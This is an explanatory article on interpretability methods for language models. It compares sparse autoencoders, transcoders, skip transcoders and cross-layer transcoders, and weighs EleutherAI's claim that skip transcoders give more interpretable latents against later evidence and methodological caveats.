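# EleutherAI's case for skip transcoders over sparse autoencoders

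## What are sparse autoencoders, transcoders and skip transcoders?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. They are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the vector of activations at one point in the model. A transcoder predicts the output of one of the model's layers from that layer's input.

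SAEs became the standard tool for this work in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argued that researchers who train SAEs on the outputs of a model's MLP layers should train transcoders instead. They preferred skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output.

### The residual stream, MLP layers and neurons

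A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens, and the MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately.

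Each layer adds its output to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the consequence: at any depth, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split a later layer's input into the separate contributions of earlier layers. (Most models also rescale the vector before each layer, a step that analysts usually treat as multiplication by a constant on any given input.)

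In its classic form an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Wout σ(Win x + bin) + bout

where x is the layer's input for one token. The matrix Win expands x into a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron. The function σ is nonlinear; a common choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Wout then brings the result back to the width of the residual stream.

A neuron's activation rises on some tokens and stays near zero on others. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, so studying the layer by looking up what each neuron responds to often fails. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is superposition. A model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, and since only a few occur on any one token, training can pack them into overlapping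 combinations of neurons with little interference. A concept then corresponds to a direction in activation space, and one neuron contributes to many such directions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how well one can tell the texts that activate a unit from those that activate other units. Neurons in Google's open model Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as a transcoder's learned units on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the sample included weaker ones. Neurons are thus a more serious baseline than the case for SAEs tends to assume, at least when looking only at the strongest activations.

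### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE searches for the directions that single neurons blur together. It has one wide hidden layer. Given an activation vector y, for example the output of an MLP layer, it computes

z = ReLU(W1 y + b1)

SAE(y) = W2 z + b2

W1 is the encoder and W2 is the decoder. Each entry of z is a latent. A latent's encoder vector is its row of W1, and the dot product of this vector with y, plus a bias, determines how active the latent is. Its decoder vector is its column of W2, which the network multiplies by that activation and adds to its output. There are many more latents than entries in y. For example, an SAE might have 32,768 latents for a model whose vectors have 768 entries.

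Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖y − SAE(y)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero on any given token. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. TopK networks drop the second term and instead keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.

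Either way, the output vector for one token is a sum of perhaps a few dozen decoder vectors chosen from thousands. A researcher can then read the texts on which a latent is active and look for what they have in common. Researchers have found in experiments that sparse latents are often easier to explain than neurons, but the loss does not directly reward interpretability. This is one reason why comparisons between methods also need experiments.

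An SAE trained on an MLP layer's outputs breaks them into features, but it doesn't show how the layer computes those outputs, because the SAE isn't trained on the layer's inputs.

### From SAEs to transcoders

A transcoder closes that gap by changing only the training target. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) explains that a transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but is trained to predict the output of a component, such as an MLP layer, from that component's input.

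The idea came up at least twice before anyone examined it closely. Sam Marks (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, described "MLP stretchers", which Max Li had suggested. The reasoning was that if interpretable units are the neurons of a sufficiently large model, one might find them by training a much wider, sparse version of the layer. The results seemed decent, but Marks and his collaborator Aaron Mueller did not pursue them. Soon afterwards, a note by Adly Templeton and three colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported experiments with networks that predict a later activation from an earlier one, including an MLP layer's output from its input. The latents were interpretable, though the team could not yet say whether they were better or worse than an SAE's. These networks were attractive because both the encoder and the decoder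 connect directly to the residual stream, which makes it much easier to follow a computation through the layer.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, credited both proposals and gave the idea its first thorough test. They trained transcoders of the form

TC(x) = W2 ReLU(W1 x + b1) + b2

to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z again holds the latents' activations. Compared with the SAE's loss, the network now starts from x, the vector going into the MLP layer, and the error measures its distance from what the layer would have put out.

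### Why transcoders make connections easier to trace

Dunefsky and colleagues were mainly interested in circuits, the chains of units in successive layers that together produce some behaviour. Suppose one SAE describes the vector going into an MLP layer and another describes a vector further on. A researcher wants to know which latents of the first SAE cause a particular latent of the second to fire. SAE latents are usually dense mixtures of neurons, so one latent may influence another through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

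On a single text, the researcher can still measure how the earlier latent influences the later one. They can change the earlier latent and record the effect on the later one, or multiply the earlier latent's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the later latent changes with it. But the gradient through the MLP layer depends on which neurons are active, so the result changes from text to text.

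Dunefsky and colleagues use the example of a latent for Polish surnames. Intervening on one text may show that this latent activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish-surname latent fires without it in other texts. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure, but doesn't show how much the connection matters in any particular text.

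With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the calculation becomes simple. An active latent in an early layer adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, this contribution is still in it when a later transcoder takes the stream as input, and the later latent's encoder vector forms a dot product with the whole sum. The direct contribution of early latent i to later latent j on the same token is therefore

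(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

Only the first factor depends on the text. The second is a fixed number that a researcher can compute from the trained weights without running the model. If it equals 0.5, an activation of 4 in the early latent always adds 2 to the later latent's input. Whether the later latent fires also depends on its bias and on everything else in the stream.

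The formula covers direct paths. When an attention head carries the contribution from one token to another, the contribution is also multiplied by the head's attention score, which does depend on the text. For longer paths, Dunefsky and colleagues apply the calculation repeatedly. They start from one latent, keep its largest contributors, then find the largest contributors to those, and merge the strongest paths into a small graph.

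They also take the dot product of a latent's encoder vector with the starting vector of every token in the model's vocabulary to see which tokens would activate the latent directly. For one latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames. In blind case studies, they worked out what latents respond to from such connections alone, before looking at any of the texts that activate them.

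### The 2024 comparison with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder latents are harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder latents, and whether transcoders poorly imitate the layers they replace. Easier tracing would be of little use if either were true.

To compare interpretability, they took 50 random latents from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, one of EleutherAI's open models, and 50 from an SAE at the same layer. They shuffled the hundred latents and looked at the texts that activated each one most, without knowing which network the latent came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable, compared with 38, 8 and 4 for the SAE. The difference of three interpretable latents is well within chance. The two sets differed more in how many of their interpretable latents seemed to fire on a single token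 whatever the context, with 16 for the SAE and 6 for the transcoder.

The test used an SAE trained on the MLP layer's inputs because a latent's activations depend only on its encoder, and a transcoder's encoder also works on MLP inputs. That is a sensible match, but the test did not include the SAEs that a transcoder would normally replace, which are trained on MLP outputs.

The second comparison does include those SAEs. It used transcoders and output SAEs trained with a range of sparsity penalties on one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Each network's output replaced the MLP layer's output while the model ran on 3.2 million tokens of web text, and the comparison plotted the model's average prediction loss against the average number of active latents. On all three models, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better.

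The differences were small in absolute terms. On each model, the plotted losses were within about a tenth of a nat (the unit of prediction loss) of each other. The researchers also note that, for lack of computing power, they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs. This may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, though they varied the sparsity penalty separately for the two methods. The result is good evidence that transcoders are no worse than SAEs, but only weak evidence that they are better.

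*Sparse Transformer* (2026) later compared a transcoder with an SAE on a model built so that each MLP layer outputs a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The transcoder finished training with an error 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the average cosine similarity between its decoder vectors and the true ones was about 53% higher. This supports transcoders in a case where the MLP layer is the kind of sparse network they assume, but MLP layers in ordinary language models may not be sparse in this way.

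### The skip connection and the rank argument

Predicting an MLP layer's output from its input is a harder task than copying the output, because the network has to reproduce the layer's computation as well as describe its result. The EleutherAI team's remedy was one additional matrix:

f(x) = W2 TopK(W1 x + b1) + Wskip x + b2

A skip transcoder multiplies the layer's input by Wskip and adds the product directly to its output, bypassing the latents. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Wskip starts at zero so that a skip transcoder, like an ordinary one, begins as a constant function. Training then adjusts Wskip to reduce the error. A skip connection would not work in an SAE because the input and target are the same vector, so the connection could copy the input to the output without using the latents.

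The theoretical case for the skip connection is that it allows the transcoder's Jacobian to have a higher rank. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that approximates how a small change to a particular input changes the output, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can move. While the same latents stay active, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active latent. Each term is the product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector, which Shabalin and Piotrowski note has rank one, so with k active latents the total rank is at most k. In a model of width 768, the MLP layer's Jacobian can have rank 768, but that of a transcoder with 32 active latents is limited to rank 32. Wskip can have full rank, so adding it removes this limit.

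A made-up layer with two inputs, purely as an illustration, shows the effect. Let it compute

0.5x + (3 ReLU(x1 − 2), 0)

The layer halves both coordinates and, when x1 is above 2, adds 3(x1 − 2) to the first, so the input (4, 6) gives (8, 3). A skip transcoder can reproduce this exactly with one latent if negative activations are set to zero. Wskip is half the identity matrix, the latent's encoder vector is (1, 0) with a bias of −2, and its decoder vector is (3, 0). The latent is active exactly when x1 exceeds 2, and it supplies the added term, which is the only nonlinear part of the layer.

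A plain transcoder needs at least two active latents to match this layer where x1 is above 2. The layer's Jacobian there has 3.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is two, and changes in x1 and x2 move the output in different directions. A single active latent can only move the output along the line of its decoder vector. One straightforward solution uses four latents for the halving, one each for the positive and negative values of each coordinate, and a fifth for the bend at 2. On the input (4, 6), three of them are active, and two of those three track only the size of a coordinate.

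The ceiling may not add much error in a real model. Different tokens activate different latents, so over a whole text a plain transcoder covers many more than k directions. If a layer responds strongly in only a few directions around each input, a low-rank map can also approximate it well.

A transcoder's Jacobian can differ from the layer's for reasons other than rank. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two for a transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the matrices agree up to scale. Almost all of the agreement came from latents that closely copy single neurons; the remaining latents on their own reached about 0.05. In the model's late layers, keeping only the MLP's own most active neurons matched or beat the transcoder on this measure, even though such a selection has the same kind of rank limit. Training optimizes a transcoder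 to match the layer's outputs, and it can do so on typical inputs while responding differently from the layer to small changes in them. Similarly, the fixed dot products used in tracing circuits are exact for the transcoder but may be only loosely true of the layer it replaces.

The skip connection adds few weights to a transcoder. For Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has a width of 768, Wskip has 768 × 768, or about 0.59 million, weights. The encoder and decoder of a transcoder with 32,768 latents have about 50 million between them, so the skip connection adds a little over 1%. A less obvious drawback is that the linear path bypasses the latents, so the list of active latents accounts for only part of the layer's output.

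## What did EleutherAI test, and how strong is the result?

The EleutherAI team trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of four small language models. They measured how well a language model could explain the latents, and how much worse the original model predicted text when a reconstruction replaced a layer's real output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that skip transcoders did better on both measures in every model. The gap in interpretability scores is too consistent to be due to sampling chance. But parts of the setup may have favoured the transcoders, and their better reconstruction depends on the skip connection.

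### The networks

The four models were Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 2 2B. The team trained SAEs and skip transcoders on all four, but plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M.

EleutherAI trained each network on 8 billion tokens, from Pythia's training corpus for the Pythia models and from a web corpus, RedPajama v2, for the other two. All used TopK, with k set to 32, 64 or 128, and had between 32,768 and 131,072 latents. The only training loss was the squared error against the MLP layer's output.

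### Scoring one latent

To measure interpretability, the team used an automated pipeline from earlier EleutherAI work. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The pipeline runs the model over 10 million tokens and records where a latent is active. It then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, four from each of ten bands of activation strength, and highlights the tokens on which the latent fires. Llama 3.1 70B writes a short explanation of the latent based on these passages. For a latent that fires on phrases like "return to", "circle back" and "retreat", the explanation might be "words for movement or change, often a return".

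Next, Llama receives the explanation with 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that do not. In the detection test, it judges whether the latent is active anywhere in each passage. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and Llama judges whether the latent fires on them. Random guessing would be right about half the time on either test. The two scores complement each other because an explanation that names the right words but misses their context can still do well on fuzzing but tends to do worse on detection.

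The team scored about 500 latents per network this way. On 50 latents they also ran simulation, a more compute-intensive test in which Llama predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

### The results

The table shows the fuzzing scores and loss increases that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose report, as percentages. A dash marks a network they did not train.

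| Model | k | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
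| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

On Pythia-160M with k = 32, Llama got 25.4% of the fuzzing judgements wrong for the SAE and 13.6% for the skip transcoder, a reduction of almost half. On Gemma, errors fell by only about a fifth, from 19.5% to 15.4%. The skip transcoder also had higher detection and simulation scores in every model. On Pythia-160M, detection rose from 70.2% to 80.9% and the simulation correlation from 0.28 to 0.47. On weak activations, explanations of transcoder latents lost accuracy more slowly than explanations of SAE latents.

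With 500 latents per network, luck in the choice of latents cannot explain these gaps. Even if individual latents' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of each average would be about one point. Luck in training is harder to rule out because the table doesn't show how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

The two Pythia-160M rows separate the effect of the transcoder from that of the skip connection. At k = 32, the plain transcoder's fuzzing score is within one point of the skip transcoder's, so nearly all of the gain in interpretability comes from switching to a transcoder. But the plain transcoder reconstructs worse than the SAE. Its loss increase is higher at both values of k, and in the team's layer-by-layer results it explains less of the variation in the MLP output at five of six layers and ties at the sixth. The skip transcoder explains more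 than the SAE at all six, so the transcoder needs the skip connection to outperform the SAE on both interpretability and reconstruction.

In the table, the plain transcoder's loss increase rises from 1.23% to 1.46% when k doubles, even though more active latents should make reconstruction easier. At least one of these networks may have trained badly, so the exact size of the plain transcoder's deficit is uncertain.

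The skip connection could also account for much of the reconstruction, since a linear map captures part of what an MLP layer does. The team did not measure how large this part is, and they suggest comparing the skip connection with a linear approximation of the layer in future work. Another control would be to give the SAE the same linear path from the MLP layer's input. If the SAE's loss then fell as far as the skip transcoder's, the reconstruction advantage would come from the linear path rather than from transcoders.

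The loss increases matter more than their small percentages suggest. In a companion paper, *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one MLP layer of Pythia-160M with a skip transcoder. The model's loss rose to that of an early version of Pythia trained on only a quarter of the data.

### Benchmark results

The team also ran three evaluations from SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. The first measures reconstruction. The second, sparse probing, tests whether a few latents are enough to classify texts, for example by sentiment or language. The third tests for absorption, in which a general latent such as "starts with the letter L" fails to activate on a word like "lion" because a more specific latent activates instead.

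Neither method did better overall on sparse probing. Skip transcoders scored higher than SAEs at five of six Pythia-160M layers and at four of the seven Llama layers that have both scores. SAEs scored higher at all three Gemma layers with both scores, by 0.9, 4.0 and 3.7 points. The paper describes skip transcoders as slightly better in later layers, which fits the Pythia results but not the Gemma results.

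This test may not reveal much about either method. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 113 probing tasks on published skip transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and on the models' own neurons. With a single unit per task, the neurons did better on 87 tasks and the transcoders on 8 for Gemma. For Llama, the neurons did better on 83 and the transcoders on 6. The remaining tasks were ties. They also found that a probe can succeed without finding a unit for the concept. On Gemma 3 4B, neurons detected particular two-word phrases very well, yet the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase.

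The absorption results are too noisy to rank the methods. SAEs had less absorption at 11 of the 18 layers tested, but the differences vary widely between layers. In Llama's first layer, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, where lower is better; in layer 14, they scored 0.1 and 52.0. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose did not expect transcoders to help, since they change what the network predicts but not the causes of absorption.

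### Does the gap come from where the networks read?

The SAEs in this experiment read the MLP layer's output, and the transcoders read its input. Latents that read the input might be easier to explain, regardless of what they are used to predict, because the MLP input is one computation closer to the text. The automated scores test whether one can tell from the text when a latent fires.

The experiment lacks a direct control, which would be an SAE trained on MLP inputs and scored with the same pipeline. The closest evidence is a blind rating by Dunefsky and colleagues, in which an SAE trained on MLP inputs scored about as well as a transcoder. That test was small and used a different model and a different kind of rating, but it is consistent with the difference in inputs explaining much of the gap EleutherAI found.

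In the companion paper, Paulo and Belrose trained an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer of Pythia-160M as their skip transcoder. Comparing the two networks' average interpretability scores might have been a better control, but they used the scores only to choose latents for another experiment, so the objection remains open.

The transcoder and the SAE read activations from different places, which matters more for explaining the result than for using it. A transcoder has to read the layer's input, so a researcher who switches from an output SAE changes both the reading site and the training objective. If the site accounts for the gap in scores, the switch still brings latents with higher scores, but it would be doubtful that the scores rise because transcoders model the layer's computation. An SAE on the MLP input might then score just as well, though it would not describe what the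 layer does.

*Sparse Transformer* offers some support for the idea that the objective matters, because it compared what each method learned with the known vectors of its test model, without relying on explanations. An SAE could in principle have found those vectors exactly, but it did worse than the transcoder in every configuration, even with the wrong number of active latents or two other versions of TopK training. In those variants, the transcoder's match to the true vectors was at least 1.5 times as close. The test model has five layers and was trained only on simple children's stories, so it is unclear how far the result applies to larger models.

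### Was the Gemma baseline weak?

At the four Gemma layers in the benchmark, the SAEs explain only 17 to 22% of the variance in the MLP output, while the skip transcoders explain 67 to 82%. SAEs from the same team explain 76 to 99% on Pythia-160M and 58 to 93% on Llama, so something seems to have gone wrong with the Gemma SAEs.

Published SAEs for the same model explain much more of the variance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, trained on the MLP output at layer 13. It explains 70% of the variance with about 16,000 latents. EleutherAI's SAE at layer 14 explains 17% with eight times as many. The two SAEs may differ in how many latents are active on a token, which would account for some of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that EleutherAI's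 SAE is a weak baseline.

Transcoders lose most of their advantage on these measures when compared with that stronger SAE. The transcoder that Ye and colleagues tested on the same layer explains 64% of the variance, less than the SAE. Their sparse probing scores are almost equal, at 0.854 for the transcoder and 0.846 for the SAE, while a model with random weights reaches 0.798. The transcoder has less absorption, 0.025 against 0.087, but the spread in both scores is larger than the difference between them. This was a plain transcoder, so the comparison does not show how a skip transcoder would have done against the stronger SAE.

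The weak baseline mainly undermines the Gemma loss figures, which show the skip transcoder's largest advantage in the table. Its effect on the interpretability scores is less clear. Gemma's SAE has the highest fuzzing score of the five SAEs, so poor reconstruction doesn't necessarily make latents hard to explain. The Pythia and Llama results are better evidence, because those SAEs reconstruct reasonably well and the skip transcoders still do better on average, but the two methods tie on loss, to the precision reported, at three of the eight Llama layers.

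### Rare and frequent latents

EleutherAI's average scores weight every latent in the sample equally, so one that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires once in twenty. But a researcher who lists the latents active on a piece of text will mostly see the ones that fire often.

This could distort the comparison, because Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose note in their appendix that transcoders have fewer frequently active latents and more rare ones than SAEs. Rare latents may get high scores more easily, because the passages without activations are random text, and a narrow subject or a single unusual word is easy to distinguish from that. Also, k fixes the total number of activations, so if a transcoder has more rare latents, some of its other latents must fire more often. If these are a few latents that fire very often, a sample of 500 latents will mostly miss them.

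EleutherAI's later work on binary latents, which are either on or off, shows that weighting can change the results. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* reports scores for a standard skip transcoder on SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model. Its fuzzing score was 0.779 when all latents counted equally, but 0.658 when each was weighted by how often it fired. These are F1 scores, which combine missed activations and false alarms, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages in the table. Its detection score was 0.670 under both weightings. On a smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, binary skip transcoders matched or beat standard ones on fuzzing when latents counted equally, but often did worse when latents were weighted, because some binary latents fired constantly and had no clear meaning.

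That study also trained SAEs, but it compared each type of network with its own binary version, not SAEs with transcoders. So it shows that weighting can reverse a ranking, but not whether it would reverse this one. Weighting could even widen the gap, because frequently active latents would count for more and the SAEs have more of them.

### What the scores do not measure

Detection and fuzzing test whether an explanation predicts when a latent fires. They do not test what the latent does to the model's output. Paulo and Belrose (2025) call this kind of scoring "entirely correlational" in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, and point out that the results also depend on the prompt given to the explaining model.

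A latent can have a clear effect on a model's output and still score badly on detection. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation when active. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6, not far above chance. The researchers propose an alternative, intervention scoring, which activates or changes a latent and tests whether the explanation fits the text the model then produces. The comparison of SAEs and transcoders did not use intervention scoring. This may matter for the ranking, because an output SAE picks out patterns in the MLP layer's output, and some of its latents might be easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them.

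A high score also does not show that a latent is important. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, the team sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups that fired equally often in total, and removed one group at a time. Nearly all groups had about the same effect on the model's loss, and only two groups, both with very high scores, had a larger effect.

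It also does not show that the explanation is complete. The same study describes a latent with perfect scores whose explanation was, roughly, "the verb 'search' and its variants". When the researchers examined the texts, they found instances of "search" on which the latent did not fire. The test did not catch the error because random passages rarely contain such cases.

In a much harder test of explanations, described in the companion paper, Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to predict the activation of every latent in the skip transcoder from that latent's explanation and the text. They then ran Pythia-160M with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. Even after they adjusted the predictions to give each latent a realistic distribution of activations, Pythia-160M did about as badly as when they replaced the MLP layer's output with zeros. They got a similar result with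 the residual-stream SAE.

The main problem was false alarms. Using the explanations, the predictor correctly ruled out an inactive latent about 80% of the time. False alarms matter less in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages than they do across the whole transcoder, where only 32 of 32,768 latents are active on a given token. At 80%, the predictor would wrongly mark about 6,500 latents as active, and even at 99% there would be over 300 false alarms. Explanations can therefore score 86% on fuzzing and still be far too vague to stand in for the latents themselves.

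Some of this vagueness may come from the written explanations rather than the latents. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose skipped the explanation and asked people to find the one passage of five that did not activate a latent. On 56 latents from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, people succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and language models ranked the latents in much the same order. The study did not include transcoders. Running it on both kinds of network would show whether the gap EleutherAI found remains without the explanation step.

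### Later direct comparisons

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) is the closest match in design. It compared SAEs and transcoders trained on MLP layers of FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. Both kinds of network had the same architecture and training setup, and both were trained to reproduce the same MLP outputs. The researchers tested three layers, each with separate MLPs for text and for image patches, and trained three networks of each kind at different levels of sparsity. For all six MLPs, the transcoders' reconstruction error at a given number of active latents was about the same as the SAEs' or modestly lower.

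These transcoders had no skip connection, so the result differs from EleutherAI's on Pythia-160M, where the plain transcoder reconstructed worse than the SAE. The result agrees with the language-model results of Dunefsky and colleagues. So whether a plain transcoder reconstructs better or worse than an SAE seems to depend on the model and the training recipe. Mazur and colleagues did not compare interpretability scores, so their study is not evidence for or against the larger part of EleutherAI's claim.

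Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the methods on a different measure, whether each finds the same latents when training starts from different random weights. They trained two output SAEs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with k = 64 and about 262,000 latents, and counted a latent as recurring if the other SAE had one with a similar encoder and decoder vector. About 5% of the SAE latents recurred, compared with about 8% for transcoders with similar settings. The transcoders were somewhat more stable, but more than 90% of latents had no close match with either method.

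## Does the skip connection help in tracing circuits?

Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better than plain ones for reconstructing circuits because they reproduce each layer with less error, but they ran no circuit experiments. This is reasonable because a researcher cannot trace the part of a computation that a transcoder fails to reconstruct. Later tests only partly support it. Skip connections generally did not help on GPT-2 small but did on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, though the Gemma evidence comes from a single prompt. On all three models, Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which takes more compute, beat transcoders that work on one layer at a time.

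### Cross-layer transcoders

A language model often strengthens the same concept in several layers in a row, and per-layer transcoders then need a new latent for it at each step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which per-layer transcoders produce a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. Their remedy is to let one latent write to many layers. A CLT's latents read the residual stream at one layer, but contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one:

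a(l) = JumpReLU(Wenc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Wdec(1→l) a(1) + Wdec(2→l) a(2) + … + Wdec(l→l) a(l)

Here x(l) is the vector going into the MLP at layer l, a(l) holds the activations of that layer's latents, and ŷ(l) is the predicted output. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training covers all layers at once. It minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty

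λ Σ tanh(c · ‖di‖ · ai)

where ai is the activation of latent i, ‖di‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant.

Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. The largest one for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the "replacement model" had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were random passages where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not describe ordinary text.

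### Attribution graphs

A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is unreliable for studying any particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add back the CLT's error at every layer and token as a constant, and they freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original model's run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, and the direct effect of one latent on another's input becomes linear.

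An attribution graph displays these effects. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. The researchers calculate the strength of each edge with the 2024 formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, with one change. Because a CLT latent can write to several layers, they replace the formula's single decoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors the latent has written before the later latent's layer. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.

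Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that leads back to one ends without an explanation. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at errors. It is computed by taking the absolute strength of every edge, rescaling each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and following all paths back from the output. If an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from errors, and that latent gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from errors, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Moderate errors at each step can therefore leave a long path mostly unexplained. A second measure, the completeness score, averages the error-free share of each node's direct inputs, so partial explanations count for more.

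### How much better are CLTs?

CLTs had higher average replacement and completeness scores than per-layer transcoders across 260 prompts on the 18-layer model. In one pair of example graphs, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders, while completeness was similar, at 0.80 and 0.78. In another pair, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 without it.

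These examples compare networks with 10 million latents each, which favours the CLT because its latents have many more weights. With 17 MLP layers, a CLT has 153 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders have 17. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the methods using the same amount of training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

The advantage may also depend on the kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders by substituting each for an image model's MLP layers and testing how well the model still classified images. CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders or slightly better, but this test didn't evaluate the graphs.

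### Why a skip connection might work as a cheap CLT

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that learned linear maps between layers, shared by all latents, could capture most of a CLT's benefit. Skip transcoders already contain something similar. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that a stack of skip transcoders behaves like an "effective CLT".

Suppose that a latent at layer l has decoder vector d. When it fires, it adds a multiple of d to the residual stream. The skip transcoder at layer l+1 reads the stream, and its linear path adds the same multiple of

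Wskip(l+1) d

to that layer's predicted output. Layer l+2 then receives both vectors, and its own linear path adds

Wskip(l+2) (d + Wskip(l+1) d)

leaving aside the rescaling before each layer. The latent therefore has a decoder vector at every later layer, as in a CLT, but training has not had to learn each one separately.

For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a width of 768, twelve skip maps have about 7 million weights in total, while a CLT with 32,768 latents per layer has about 2 billion decoder weights. But a skip map is much less flexible. A CLT can learn a separate output for each latent at each later layer. A skip map applies one linear rule to all of a layer's latents, and in 768 dimensions it can set the result independently for at most 768 of them. It also acts on everything in the stream, whereas a CLT's latent writes to later layers only when it fires.

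### Results on GPT-2 and Llama

Lindsey and colleagues worked at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode. Two of them, Shabalin and Paulo, had also written the paper that proposed skip transcoders, so the negative result does not come only from researchers with competing ideas.

For GPT-2 small, they trained each design on 100 million tokens, sized to have roughly equal numbers of weights, and computed replacement scores on 260 prompts. CLTs generally scored highest, although per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Adding skip connections to the per-layer transcoders lowered their reconstruction error at the same sparsity, as it had in EleutherAI's experiment, but the skip versions generally had lower replacement scores than the plain ones, except when very few latents were active.

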